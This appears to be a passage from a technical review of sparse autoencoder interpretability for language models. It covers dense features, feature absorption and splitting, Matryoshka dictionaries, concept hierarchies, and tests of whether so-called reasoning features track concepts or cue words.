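Even if the binding explanation is right, these features are abstract in a different sense from the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Their activation can indicate that a passage has returned to an earlier idea, but a fixed label can't capture which idea, because that depends on the passage. When Sun and colleagues had a language model describe one such feature from examples in a single text, its descriptions were specific, such as mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet. With examples from different texts, they became as vague as "referring to a specific action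 or event". Some later SAE designs train features to stay active over a passage.

### Density and abstractness

Sun and colleagues explain less than half of the dense features they found, and suspect that some of the rest are noisy combinations of sparse features. Their classification is also based mainly on one model and one family of SAEs.

Anthropic's study of a different model, using a different method, provides partial support. Its researchers found plausible interpretations for six of the ten densest features in a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. Many concerned tokenization or grammar, including features for commas, line breaks and words unlikely to end a sentence. The researchers had expected such a large dictionary to split dense features into rarer ones. These ten remained, and the researchers took this as a sign that all of them may have an interpretable role. They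 found no opposed pairs, but a transcoder would not necessarily produce a pair for a quantity that an SAE splits in two, because transcoder features describe the changes a model makes to its vectors.

How often a feature is active is a poor guide to how abstract it is. Layer 25 has the dense feature for words beginning with "m", but also one for words beginning with "br" that is active on only 0.6% of tokens. Both concern spelling, though the first is active 25 times as often. Likewise, the features that may track the ideas of a passage are dense, while the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active only on a narrow subject. Discarding every feature active on more than 10% of tokens before looking for concepts would remove many features for punctuation, grammar and spelling, but might also remove those that track a passage's ideas.

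## General features that are absorbed, split or spread over groups

Researchers can lose general features by discarding dense ones, but SAE training also removes some. In feature absorption, a general feature stops activating on cases that a narrower feature covers. In feature splitting, several narrower features replace the general one. Both increase sparsity, and the language model may still have the general concept in either case.

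### Why absorption lowers the loss

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by a unit vector $g$ and the word "short" by a perpendicular unit vector $s$. "Short" starts with S, so the model's vector at that word is $g + s$. For simplicity, let the vector at any other word that starts with S be $g$ alone.

An SAE with a separate feature for each direction needs both of them for "short", each with an activation of 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2λ. It can do better by changing the direction of the "short" feature to $(g+s)/\sqrt{2}$, which also has length one. With an activation of √2, this feature rebuilds the vector by itself:

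$$\sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{g+s}{\sqrt{2}} = g+s .$$

The penalty falls to about 1.41λ, one feature is active instead of two, and the reconstruction is still exact.

The general feature must now be inactive on "short", because otherwise the reconstruction would contain $g$ twice. The encoder can do this with the weights $g - s$, whose dot product is 1 with $g$ and 0 with $g + s$.

| Word | Vector | Separate features: "starts with S", "short" | After absorption: "starts with S", "short" |
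|---|---|---|---|
| Another word with S | $g$ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| "short" | $g + s$ | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |

The general feature's decoder direction still stands for "starts with S", but the feature now activates on words that start with S except "short".

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect and proved that it lowers the loss when one property implies another. The average reduction is proportional to how often the more specific property occurs, so a general feature may well fail to activate on its most common instances.

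They also trained SAEs on artificial vectors with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when a narrower feature occurred only together with a more general one. Absorption was weaker when the narrower feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. The general feature was then still active when both occurred, but at 0.67 instead of 1. Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no penalty on the size of activations, because the freed feature can help reconstruct something else.

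Under a strong penalty, the general feature can instead displace the specific ones. *HiPACE* (2026) also calls this absorption, and derives when it pays. Suppose apples, bananas and pears are all present, and each fruit's vector has a distinguishing part of length $\alpha$. With $k$ fruits, a single "fruit" feature is the cheaper description once

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

For three fruits and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.375. In the rest of this section, absorption means the loss of cases from a general feature.

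### The first letters of words

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model, Gemma-2-2B, using the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features. Their test case was the first letter of a word. This is a property of spelling, not an abstract concept, but it is more general than any single word, and the right answer is known for every word.

For each letter they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activation vectors, and compared it with the SAE feature closest to it in direction. No SAE did as well as the probes. At a low L0, the features rarely activated on the wrong letter but missed many words with the right one. At a high L0, the features missed fewer words but activated on the wrong letter more often.

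One feature in layer 3 was active on most words that start with S, but not on "short", even though the model can spell it. A feature for variants of "short" was active instead. The cosine between this feature's direction and the probe's was 0.12, about a fifth of the general feature's, but its activation was about five times as strong. It therefore contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the general feature normally does.

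The model relied on that contribution. The researchers prompted it to name the first letter of "short" and compared the score for "S" with the average score for the other letters. Removing the "short" feature reduced the difference by more than 6, while removing any other feature had an effect well below 0.5. Removing only the part of the "short" feature unrelated to the probe's direction had no significant effect.

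To measure how common this is, they looked at words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the letter's main features. They counted a word as absorbed if one other feature had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and that feature's direction overlapped with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including some for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rates were higher in larger dictionaries and at lower L0.

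This measure probably underestimates absorption, because it misses cases where the general feature is weakly active or where several features share the absorbed part. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) extended it to cover both cases. It compared dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features across seven SAE designs. Absorption worsened with dictionary size in all seven, though only slightly in one.

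When a feature fails the surface-form test, a probe can help show whether absorption is the cause, because it can still detect the general direction on inputs where the feature is inactive.

Gaps also make steering less reliable. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter the model named by turning off the feature for the correct letter and turning on another letter's feature. With the best SAEs, this often worked in layers 7 to 9. But it changed the answer completely for some words and had no effect on others, as one would expect if other features represented the letter for some words.

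### From one feature to eleven

Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in the smallest of the three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. They found two features in its place in the middle-sized dictionary and eleven in the largest.

Splitting can be harmless if the resulting features together cover the same cases. Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words that start with a capital L and another for words that start with a lowercase l. Using both instead of one improved detection of words starting with either letter by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each further feature added less than 0.01. Both features have accurate descriptions, and a researcher can recover the general property by checking whether either is active. An absorbed feature is more misleading because its apparent description is wrong in cases that are hard to predict.

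Splitting can also be an extreme case of absorption. If every word that starts with S had its own feature containing the general direction $g$, the general feature would never need to be active, and the SAE could use its place in the dictionary for something else. Only the narrower features would then contain $g$. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) give punctuation as an example in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. Every comma is a punctuation mark, so the direction of a comma feature can include the general punctuation direction even when the dictionary has no feature for punctuation as a whole.

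General features may not keep disappearing as dictionaries grow. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that if a model builds its vectors from a fixed set of basic features, larger dictionaries should recover more of them. A general feature might split at an intermediate size, but it should return once the dictionary has room for both it and its special cases.

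They tested this on two embedding models, which represent a whole text as a single vector, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. In dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had matches in every larger dictionary. They also examined three hierarchies, for word prefixes, geography and species. At every level, recovery was best in one of the two largest dictionaries, and some general features did disappear and then return.

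These results seem to conflict with those of Karvonen and colleagues, who found more absorption at 65,000 features than at 4,000. Sparsity may explain the difference. The theory of Peng and colleagues allows the SAE as many active features as the model uses, so combining two of them brings no benefit. If most SAEs for language models have too low an L0, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue, combining features would help at any dictionary size. Vectors for individual tokens may also contain far more distinct features than vectors for whole texts, in which case even a very large dictionary could still be at the intermediate stage.

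### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, change the training so that general features keep their special cases. Bussmann and colleagues ordered the features in a dictionary of 65,536 and required the first 2,048 to reconstruct each vector as well as possible without the rest. They required the same of the first 6,144, the first 14,336 and the first 30,720, and finally of the whole dictionary. Apart from a small auxiliary term, the loss is the sum of the five errors:

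$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m}\Big\lVert x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i \Big\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $m$ takes each of the five sizes.

Suppose that "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 features and "short" is among the last. If the general feature is inactive on "short", the four smaller dictionaries can't supply $g$, which adds 1 to each of their errors. Absorption saves only one active feature in return. When the general feature is active, the "short" feature doesn't need to include $g$ and can represent just what is particular to the word.

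This pattern appeared in a small model trained on children's stories. A standard dictionary with 300 features had one for female words such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 features, the corresponding feature was inactive on "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own features. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 features had separate features for both names and a general feature that still covered them.

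In Gemma-2-2B, they compared Matryoshka SAEs with standard BatchTopK SAEs of the same size. The table gives the results at an L0 of 40.

| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Average number of features per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained by the reconstruction | 70% | 72% |

Training took about 50% longer. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption grew only slightly with size in just one design, Matryoshka SAEs.

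Some of the other reported advantages of Matryoshka SAEs are less certain. They did much better on two tests of whether removing a few features removes one concept and leaves others intact. But Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that scores on both tests could fall as an SAE was trained longer, and concluded that researchers shouldn't use either test to evaluate SAEs. Chanin did not audit the absorption measure.

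Artificial data provide a separate check because the true features are known. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features better than four other designs, even though they reconstructed the vectors poorly. This supports the idea that they reconstruct less accurately partly because they avoid merging features.

Nesting can also distort the general features it protects. Suppose a general property has three special cases, each present in 15% of the inputs that have the property. A small dictionary with only one feature to cover them all minimizes its average squared error by adding 0.15 of each special case to the general direction, which lowers the error from 0.45 to about 0.38. *Feature Hedging* (2025) examines how correlated features mix in this way when a dictionary is too narrow, and tests whether weighting the nested dictionaries differently helps. *Attribution-Guided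 Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka training does not guarantee the same general features in every training run or at every sparsity level.

### Whether features form meaningful hierarchies

Low absorption of first letters does not show that a dictionary arranges concepts sensibly, with "chicken" under "bird" and "bird" under "animal". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, June 2026) tested this with six SAE designs, using only images, run through CLIP, the vision model DINOv2 and the image-processing part of Gemma 4.

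Most of the SAEs don't state which feature belongs under which, so the researchers inferred it from how often one feature is active when another is. They then checked the resulting hierarchies against several requirements:

- A parent feature should be more general than its children, and the children should resemble one another.
- The parent should be active whenever a child is, and usually at least as strongly.
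- When the parent is active, at least one child usually should be too.
- The parent's activation should rise with that of its children.

About a third of the features in a standard TopK SAE for CLIP fitted into a hierarchy. Parent features were usually more general than their children, and children of the same parent resembled each other. But parents and children were rarely active together, and their activation strengths were largely inconsistent.

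Most of the hierarchies had only two levels. The exception was a Matryoshka design that nests limits on the number of active features instead of dictionary sizes. It placed 1,147 of 3,341 features at the third level or deeper. Bussmann and colleagues' version, which nests dictionary sizes, reduced absorption, but its parent features were hardly more general than their children. A design with a fixed two-level hierarchy did worse, since its child features tended either to be more general than their parents or to have no clear meaning.

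The measure of generality affects these comparisons. Grandien and colleagues treated features with lower scores on Pach and colleagues' image-similarity measure as more general. But a meaningless feature also activates on dissimilar images, so it can be scored as very general. The low scores may therefore reflect noisy features as well as badly ordered ones.

The study also found a softer form of absorption that persisted in both Matryoshka designs. When a parent feature and its child were both active, the parent tended to be weaker when the child was stronger. An SAE can therefore pass a test that only checks whether the general feature is active, even though the feature's strength is a poor guide to how strongly the general concept is present.

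Two examples show what we can and can't learn about abstraction from a hierarchy of features. A feature for birds had features for various kinds of bird under it, and the one for chickens had features for roosters, hens and eggs under it. The bird feature also covered angels, probably because of their wings and feathers. Another feature grouped swimming pools and fishing ponds with billiard tables. These look very different, but captions often use the word "pool" for both swimming pools and billiards, and CLIP learned from captions. Although this feature is at the top of its hierarchy and responds to varied images, those images are linked largely by a shared word.

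A parent feature may also be active whenever its child is without having any real connection to it, because a dense feature can meet that condition by chance. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a condition on how parents and children contribute to the reconstruction. Its design was much better than existing SAEs at finding parent–child pairs.

### Concepts held by groups of features

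If training tends to break general features into narrower ones, a group of features may together represent a concept that none of them represents alone. Parts of speech are a convenient test because linguists have labelled them in large collections of text. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, looked for such groups near the end of Llama-3-8B, using an SAE with 131,072 features and about 250,000 words of labelled English.

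They trained a classifier for each part of speech and ranked the features by how much they supported its decisions. For each category, they then grouped the fewest top-ranked features needed for at least one to be active on 95% of the words. Together, these groups contained 498 features, 12% of which belonged to more than one group. A classifier that used only these 498 features was about as accurate as one that used the whole dictionary, at roughly 88%. When they replaced half of the 498 with random features, accuracy fell to 69%.

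The groups were far from exclusive. They averaged 0.27 on a measure where 0.06 is chance and 1 means that a group is active only on its own part of speech. Some of the overlap followed word forms. For example, verb and noun features overlapped on words such as "drink", which can be either.

It is also unclear how much of this result reflects grammar rather than vocabulary. When each word was given a random part of speech, a classifier reached only 54% accuracy on these labels, so memorising words does not explain the whole result. But a classifier using the model's input embeddings, which contain no information from context, also reached 88%. Embeddings can place similar words close together, so the classifier could generalise from one noun to another without the model having analysed the sentence.

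Small groups of features are particularly weak evidence of abstraction. English has few determiners, such as "the" and "a", so a handful of features for individual words can cover nearly all of them. Bondielli and colleagues therefore interpret small groups mainly as a sign that a category has few word forms.

Other concepts have an internal order that a group of features might preserve. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B represents days, ages, temperatures and colours along curved shapes, or manifolds, on which neighbouring points have similar meanings. The days of the week form a loop. When they moved the model's activity gradually from the point for Wednesday to the point for Thursday, its output probabilities also changed smoothly.

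An SAE can represent such a loop in two ways. If the loop is a circle of radius one, four features pointing right, left, up and down can rebuild every point on it, with at most two active at once. None of the four stands for a day, but their activations together give the position on the circle. The SAE can also use seven features, one for each day. For a day halfway between right and up, the sparsity penalty is about 1.41λ with the first method and λ with the second, so the penalty encourages separate features for the days, just as it encourages absorption.

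Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs mix the two solutions. Some features respond to narrow ranges of a concept, while others overlap and repeat information. In artificial data, a compact group represented each shape best when about four features were active per vector, the number the researchers had allowed for. With fewer active features, the SAE split the shape among unrelated groups, and with many more, it used redundant features that had little individual meaning.

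To recover the groups afterwards, the researchers looked for features that are active together more or less often than chance would predict. The features for days of the week have to be grouped by how rarely they are active together, because a Wednesday feature and a Thursday feature may never be active on the same token. The method recovered the known shapes in artificial data. It is less reliable in real models because many features respond to a mixture of things, but the researchers consider it the best option for now.

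### When a group amounts to an abstraction

A group of features for individual words can cover any category, even one the model doesn't represent. For example, if a group contained the features for "rate", "by" and "Wednesday", each of those words would activate at least one feature in it. Coverage is therefore weak evidence that a group represents something general, and other evidence is needed.

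One test of whether a group represents nouns is whether some of its features are active on a noun that wasn't used to select them. Bondielli and colleagues tested their groups on new text, where recall was mostly 95% or higher, but new text repeats many of the same words. On a separate set of simple sentences, the groups covered an average of 94% of the correct labels, but only 19% of the labels they indicated were correct. Selecting the features without certain words, then testing on those words, would give a clearer answer.

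Stronger evidence would be a shared component that the model uses. The "short" feature responds to one word, but its direction contains a "starts with S" component, which the model used to name the letter. A group of such features contains a general property, even though each feature is tied to one word. The property is in the component their directions share, so a list of the words that activate them would not reveal it. The order of days or temperatures provides similar evidence, since a list of seven words would give no reason to expect smooth changes between neighbours.

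The same test could apply to token-in-context features for "rate" and "taux" in texts about monetary policy. If both directions contain the monetary-policy direction, removing only that part should make words about central banks less likely in both English and French. The two features would then represent the topic together, although neither passes the translation test alone. Whether they count as one abstract feature or two token-level ones would depend on whether one counts groups or single features. If the two directions have nothing in common, they are just two token-level features that a researcher has grouped.

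## Testing whether a feature follows a concept or its cue words

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is full of words such as "wait", "but" and "let". To find features that represent reasoning, researchers commonly select those that are more active on this text than on ordinary text. A feature that detects only the word "wait" could also be selected, because the word is far less common in ordinary text.

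Ma and colleagues tested features selected in this way on six open models. They inserted the features' cue words into ordinary text, then had a language model search for counterexamples. They also give a mathematical reason why an SAE might represent the cue but fail to represent the reasoning.

### Why sparsity can favor a cue

When a model backtracks, the word "wait" may be the same each time, while nearly everything else varies, such as which step was wrong and what replaces it. Ma and colleagues describe the activation vector in such a case as

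$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g .$$

The cue has a fixed direction $v_1$ and a fixed strength $a$. The random vector $g$ represents everything that varies. It has no preferred direction within a space of $n$ dimensions, and its average squared length is 1, so $b$ sets the size of the varied part.

They assume that the dictionary already contains the right directions, one for the cue and one for each of the $n$ dimensions. If the loss is the squared error plus a sparsity penalty of $\lambda$ times the total activation, the best solution moves every component $\lambda/2$ closer to zero and removes any component smaller than $\lambda/2$.

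The cue is a single component, so it loses $\lambda/2$ once. The varied part has $n$ components with a typical size of only $b/\sqrt{n}$, and most of them can fall below the threshold. On average, the share of the varied part's squared size that survives is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}.$$

Suppose $b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, so the threshold is 0.1. The last column of the table uses an exact formula from the proof, which gives lower values than the bound.

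| Varied dimensions | Typical size of a component | $u$ | Bound on the surviving share | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 2 | 5% | 1.2% |
| 900 | 0.03 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

A cue with strength 1 keeps 0.9 of that strength in every row. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK SAEs. For instance, with 10 active features and 900 varied dimensions, at most 19% of the varied part remains.

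The varied part disappears here because it is spread thinly, even though the dictionary has a direction for each piece. In feature absorption, by contrast, a general feature fails to activate in some cases because a narrower feature covers them.

However, the mathematics doesn't require $v_1$ to stand for a word. If a language model had one direction present whenever it abandoned a line of thought, the SAE would keep that direction as easily as the one for "wait". The theorem therefore explains why an SAE would keep the cue instead of the reasoning if reasoning has no stable direction, but it doesn't show that reasoning lacks one. Real reasoning probably also has recurring patterns that a large dictionary could learn, whereas the random vector $g$ has none. Ma and colleagues present their theoretical model as a simplified motivation for their experiments.

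### Inserting cue words into ordinary text

For the experiments, they took written reasoning from two collections, one on hard mathematics problems and one on general questions. The ordinary text came from the Pile, a large public corpus. They cut every text to 64 tokens, recorded each feature's highest activation in it, and ranked the features by Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean on reasoning} - \text{mean on ordinary text}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}} .$$

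The 100 highest-ranked features became the candidates. Their average $d$ ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, depending on the model, layer and collection. If activations followed bell curves, a feature with a $d$ of 1 would activate more on a random reasoning passage than on a random ordinary one 76% of the time. The typical candidate was therefore a fairly unreliable detector of reasoning from the start.

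Next, the researchers found the tokens and short phrases that activated each candidate feature most and inserted a few of them into ordinary passages. They tried eight methods of insertion, such as putting three tokens at the beginning. For each method, they computed $d$ again between passages with and without the inserted tokens, and they kept the largest effect for each feature.

The main experiments cover 14 combinations of three models, several layers and the two collections. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the candidates responded to the inserted tokens. Adding up all 14 gives the following distribution.

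| Effect of the inserted tokens | Share of candidates |
|---|---|
| Large ($d$ of at least 0.8) | 44% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 12% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 18% |
| Negligible | 26% |

Eight further configurations cover three more models and two other ways of ranking features. Across all 22 configurations, the share of candidate features that responded ranged from about 43% to 96%. The Gemma 2 models were at the low end, with mostly weak effects. Only 1% to 8% of their candidates showed a large effect, compared with 23% to 66% in the main configurations. Dependence on cue words therefore varies a good deal between models, or between the SAEs trained on them.

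Another group has replicated the result. In *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026) reran the procedure on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. They found large effects for 46 features, medium for 12, small for 21 and negligible for 21, compared with Ma and colleagues' counts of 46, 12, 19 and 23.

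A feature can have a large $d$ even if a few inserted tokens activate it less strongly than reasoning does. Ma and colleagues report activations for one configuration, layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B with the mathematics collection. The average over features and texts was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after insertion and 558 on reasoning, so the inserted tokens closed nearly the whole gap. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, about a third of the way to the 144 measured on reasoning. A few very active features probably dominate the averages.

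A feature that activates weakly on any "wait" but strongly on real backtracking would also count as token-dependent under the insertion test.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

In each configuration, up to 20 of the features that had resisted the inserted tokens went through a harder test, for a total of 248 features across the 14 main configurations. Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google, read passages that activated a feature and guessed what the feature responded to. It then wrote text that contained the suspected pattern but no reasoning, and reworded some of the reasoning passages without changing their meaning. It wrote five texts of each kind per round and stopped once three of each kind had worked, or after ten rounds.

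A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample only if it activated the feature at more than half its maximum on the reasoning samples. A paraphrase counted only if activation fell below 5% of that maximum.

None of the 248 features or the other 126 from the other configurations qualified as a reasoning feature. One feature in Gemma-3-4B was active when the model started to work out how many marbles a girl has. It was about equally active on "First, I need to wipe the table. It is covered in crumbs from dinner." When Gemini rewrote the marble problem without the phrase "First, I need to", the feature was inactive, although the arithmetic was the same. Another feature responded to words from school arithmetic problems, such as "eggs" and "sharing", even in a recipe.

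With enough attempts, a search like this could probably find three counterexamples for almost any feature, including a good one. The experiment doesn't measure how often the features go wrong on ordinary text or compare them with features that have already passed other tests, such as the one for code errors. But the counterexamples weren't hard to find. Ma and colleagues report that 31% of 153 features needed only one round, which means that at least three of five attempts of each kind worked.

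### Reasoning, planning and phrases

The counterexamples are stronger evidence that the label "reasoning" is wrong than that the features only detect phrases. Some of the texts that supposedly contain no reasoning do contain it. In one, a person solves a practical problem step by step, looking up the recommended pressure for a car's tyres and working out which tyre looks low.

Some of the paraphrases also remove something the feature might represent. In one original passage, the writer plans how to answer a question about the ethics of AI. The paraphrase keeps the topic but drops the plan, stating only that the risks are greatest when developers collect data. A feature for planning should therefore be inactive on the paraphrase.

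Several of the features might therefore represent a writer announcing the next step. This concept is broader than a specific phrase but narrower than reasoning, and it would fit both the marbles and the table examples. Distinguishing such a feature from a detector for "First, I need to" would require paraphrases that keep the announcement but change its wording, such as "My opening move will be to clear the table". Most of the published paraphrases change both the announcement and the wording.

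The way the researchers chose the candidates also limits the conclusion. In the first 64 tokens of a long solution, a writer mostly restates the problem and announces a plan. Backtracking and checking tend to come later, so features for these steps were less likely to be selected. This may be why so many of the published features respond to phrases like "I need to".

The two collections also shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 candidate features for a given layer of a Gemma 3 model. A feature for reasoning in general should have ranked high for both, so the small overlap suggests that the selection mostly picked features that respond to each collection's style and vocabulary.

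Lin and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail paraphrase test with a graded one. For each passage, they compared the feature's activation on the original, on a paraphrase, on the original tokens in random order, and on an unrelated text. The share of activation that the paraphrase retains is

$$R_{\text{para}} = \frac{z_{\text{para}} - z_{\text{unrelated}}}{z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{unrelated}}},$$

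and the same formula gives the share for the shuffled tokens. Suppose a feature's activation is 10 on the original, 6 on the paraphrase, 4 on the shuffled tokens and 2 on the unrelated text. The paraphrase retains half of the activation and the shuffled tokens a quarter, so the feature depends more on meaning than on the words alone.

Features that had responded weakly to inserted tokens generally did better on this test too, and they depended on a wider range of the preceding text. Lin and colleagues measured this range by estimating each earlier token's share of the influence on a feature's activation and computing the entropy of those shares. In Gemma-2-2B, a feature for the name "Robert" had an entropy of about 1 bit, and one for expressions of uncertainty had about 5, out of a possible 7. When they paired candidate reasoning features that had responded weakly to inserted tokens with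 ones that had responded strongly, the weakly responding feature had the higher entropy in 73% to 84% of pairs.

Some of the features that failed the search for counterexamples therefore depend on much more than a few words. The correlation with paraphrasing was weak, though, at 0.27 across 96 features. Depending on a wide range of context also doesn't make a feature abstract, since a feature for formal style could depend on a whole paragraph.

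### Evidence from steering

Other groups defend the idea of reasoning features mainly with steering experiments. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) accepts both sets of results. It notes that steering these features can change a model's written reasoning or strategy, but that tests with inserted cues and paraphrases can still cast doubt on what the features represent.

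Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, deliberately started with cue words. They chose ten words that suggest uncertainty, reflection or exploration and that appear much more often in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than in formal solutions. They then scored each feature by comparing its share of the SAE's activation near these words (from two tokens before to three after) with its share elsewhere. They lowered the score for features concentrated on only a few of the ten words, so a detector for "wait" alone would not rank high.

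The researchers read examples for the 200 highest-scoring features and judged that 46 represented uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They studied seven of these more closely by steering DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with one at a time. All seven raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 53% to between 57% and 67%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the largest gain was four more correct answers. On MATH-500, a larger set of mathematics problems, the best feature raised the score from 93.2% to 95.4%. But the researchers had chosen the seven partly based on their MATH-500 results, and most of the 46 features improved that score little or not at all.

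A comparison by Lin and colleagues makes the gains harder to interpret. Amplifying a random fifth of the dictionary in the same DeepSeek model raised its MATH-500 result by 3.6 percentage points, nearly as much as the 3.9 points from steering with one feature that ranked high on Galichin and colleagues' score. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B did not improve on a different benchmark, whichever features the researchers amplified. Lin and colleagues note that the DeepSeek model sometimes produces degenerate output without steering, while the other two do not. Some of its gain may therefore come from preventing degenerate output rather than from better reasoning.

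Galichin and colleagues also report that their features are absent from the model before its training on reasoning. This shows that the training added the features, but the training also made the model write the cue words far more often.

Ma and colleagues used the same SAE, but they found their candidates through their own comparison with ordinary text and did not test these 46 features. Their steering experiment covered only the three highest-ranked features in one layer of Gemma-3-12B. Steering with each of the three lowered accuracy on difficult science questions, in the worst case from 38% to 14%. This is weak evidence too, because strong steering with almost any feature can damage a model.

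Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) addressed the objection about cue words more directly in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*. They selected one feature for each of five strategies, including backtracking, planning and checking an answer by another method. They compared steering the model with these features to making each strategy's typical words more likely. If the features only promoted a few cue words, the two methods should work about equally well. They used three language models to judge whether the resulting text showed more of the strategy than unsteered text did.

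| Method | Success on AIME | Success on science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Making the typical words more likely | 41% | 49% |
| Steering with one SAE feature | 76% | 87% |

The difference was also large for backtracking alone. Steering with a feature succeeded in 69% to 81% of cases, while promoting words succeeded in 29% to 40%. These features therefore do more than promote a short list of words by the same amount.

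But Fang and colleagues trained their SAEs on each model's last layer, which is followed only by the conversion into token scores. Adding a feature's direction there therefore raises the scores of some words and lowers others in a nearly fixed pattern. The comparison may be between a crude list of promoted words and a much finer one that covers the whole vocabulary. They also chose as candidates features for which at least two of the ten most promoted tokens were typical words for the strategy. A stricter test would steer the features while preventing the model from writing those words, then check whether it still backtracks.

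Copying features from one run of a model into another gives a different kind of evidence. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein ran Pythia models on school mathematics problems with and without a prompt to reason step by step. They then copied a small set of features from the run with the prompt into the run without it, which raised the probability of the answer. The copied features carried something useful, but it could have been an intermediate result or the format of the answer rather than a general reasoning process.

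Steering with features can make a model better at resisting harmful requests even when most of those features don't recognise harmful intent. In one safety study, another group had selected 25 features by comparing harmful requests with the same requests hidden inside a longer prompt meant to get around a model's refusals. Steering with these features made the model better at resisting such prompts, but Lin and colleagues found that 21 of them were active almost only at the first position in the text. Steering with those 21 alone raised successful resistance from 51% to 91%, while steering with the other four left it at 50%. The selection method had mostly picked out features that differed by position, because the plain requests came first in the text and the hidden ones did not.

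### Reasoning spread over several features

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to individual features selected by contrast. They don't rule out features that respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning that the model represents nonlinearly or across many features. The theorem makes a spread-out representation plausible, because it describes a behaviour whose varied part has no single direction.

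*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) provides some evidence for this possibility. Its SAE produces one set of feature activations for a whole step of a solution, and a small neural network uses the full set to predict whether the step is correct and logical. The network was at least 10% more accurate than always guessing the more common answer. That baseline is weak, however, because the wording of a step can also indicate whether it is correct.

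Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, show how much wording and format can explain. They took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from a model's training and trained an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B's activations on these solutions. A selected group of the SAE's features clearly separated the high-reward solutions from the low-reward ones. But a simple classifier that used only the solutions' words ranked a high-reward solution above a low-reward one about 75% of the time on new examples.

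The good and bad solutions differed largely in whether they were finished. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the good solutions and 69% of the bad ones, so the features may have represented completeness more than quality. An SAE trained on general text had no feature that clearly separated the two groups, which suggests that the first SAE had overfitted its small training set. The study was small, but comparing features with the text alone, as it did, would strengthen any claim about a group of reasoning features.

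Removing the cue words from the passages would be an even stronger test. Wang and colleagues did this for backtracking, and SAEs trained on longer stretches of text still detected most cases, so the model's activity contains information about backtracking beyond those words.

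## Why interpretability scores do not measure abstractness

Writing paraphrases and counterexamples takes many attempts per feature, so researchers rarely do it for a whole dictionary. They usually report an average automated interpretability score instead, which measures how accurately written descriptions of features predict where they activate. Features that activate on a single token are the easiest to describe, so a dictionary that contained nothing else could score very well. Many have nonetheless treated a high average as evidence that an SAE has found what the model represents.

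### Detection and fuzzing

To compute the score, a language model first reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short description. A model then uses the description to predict the feature's activity on other passages. In an early version of the method, it estimated the activation of every token, which is expensive. Many researchers now use two cheaper tasks that Paulo and colleagues proposed in 2024:

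- **Detection:** the model decides which passages contain a token that activates the feature.
- **Fuzzing:** every passage has some tokens marked, and the model decides in which passages the marks are on tokens that activate the feature.

Some studies report the model's accuracy on these tasks. Others report the AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

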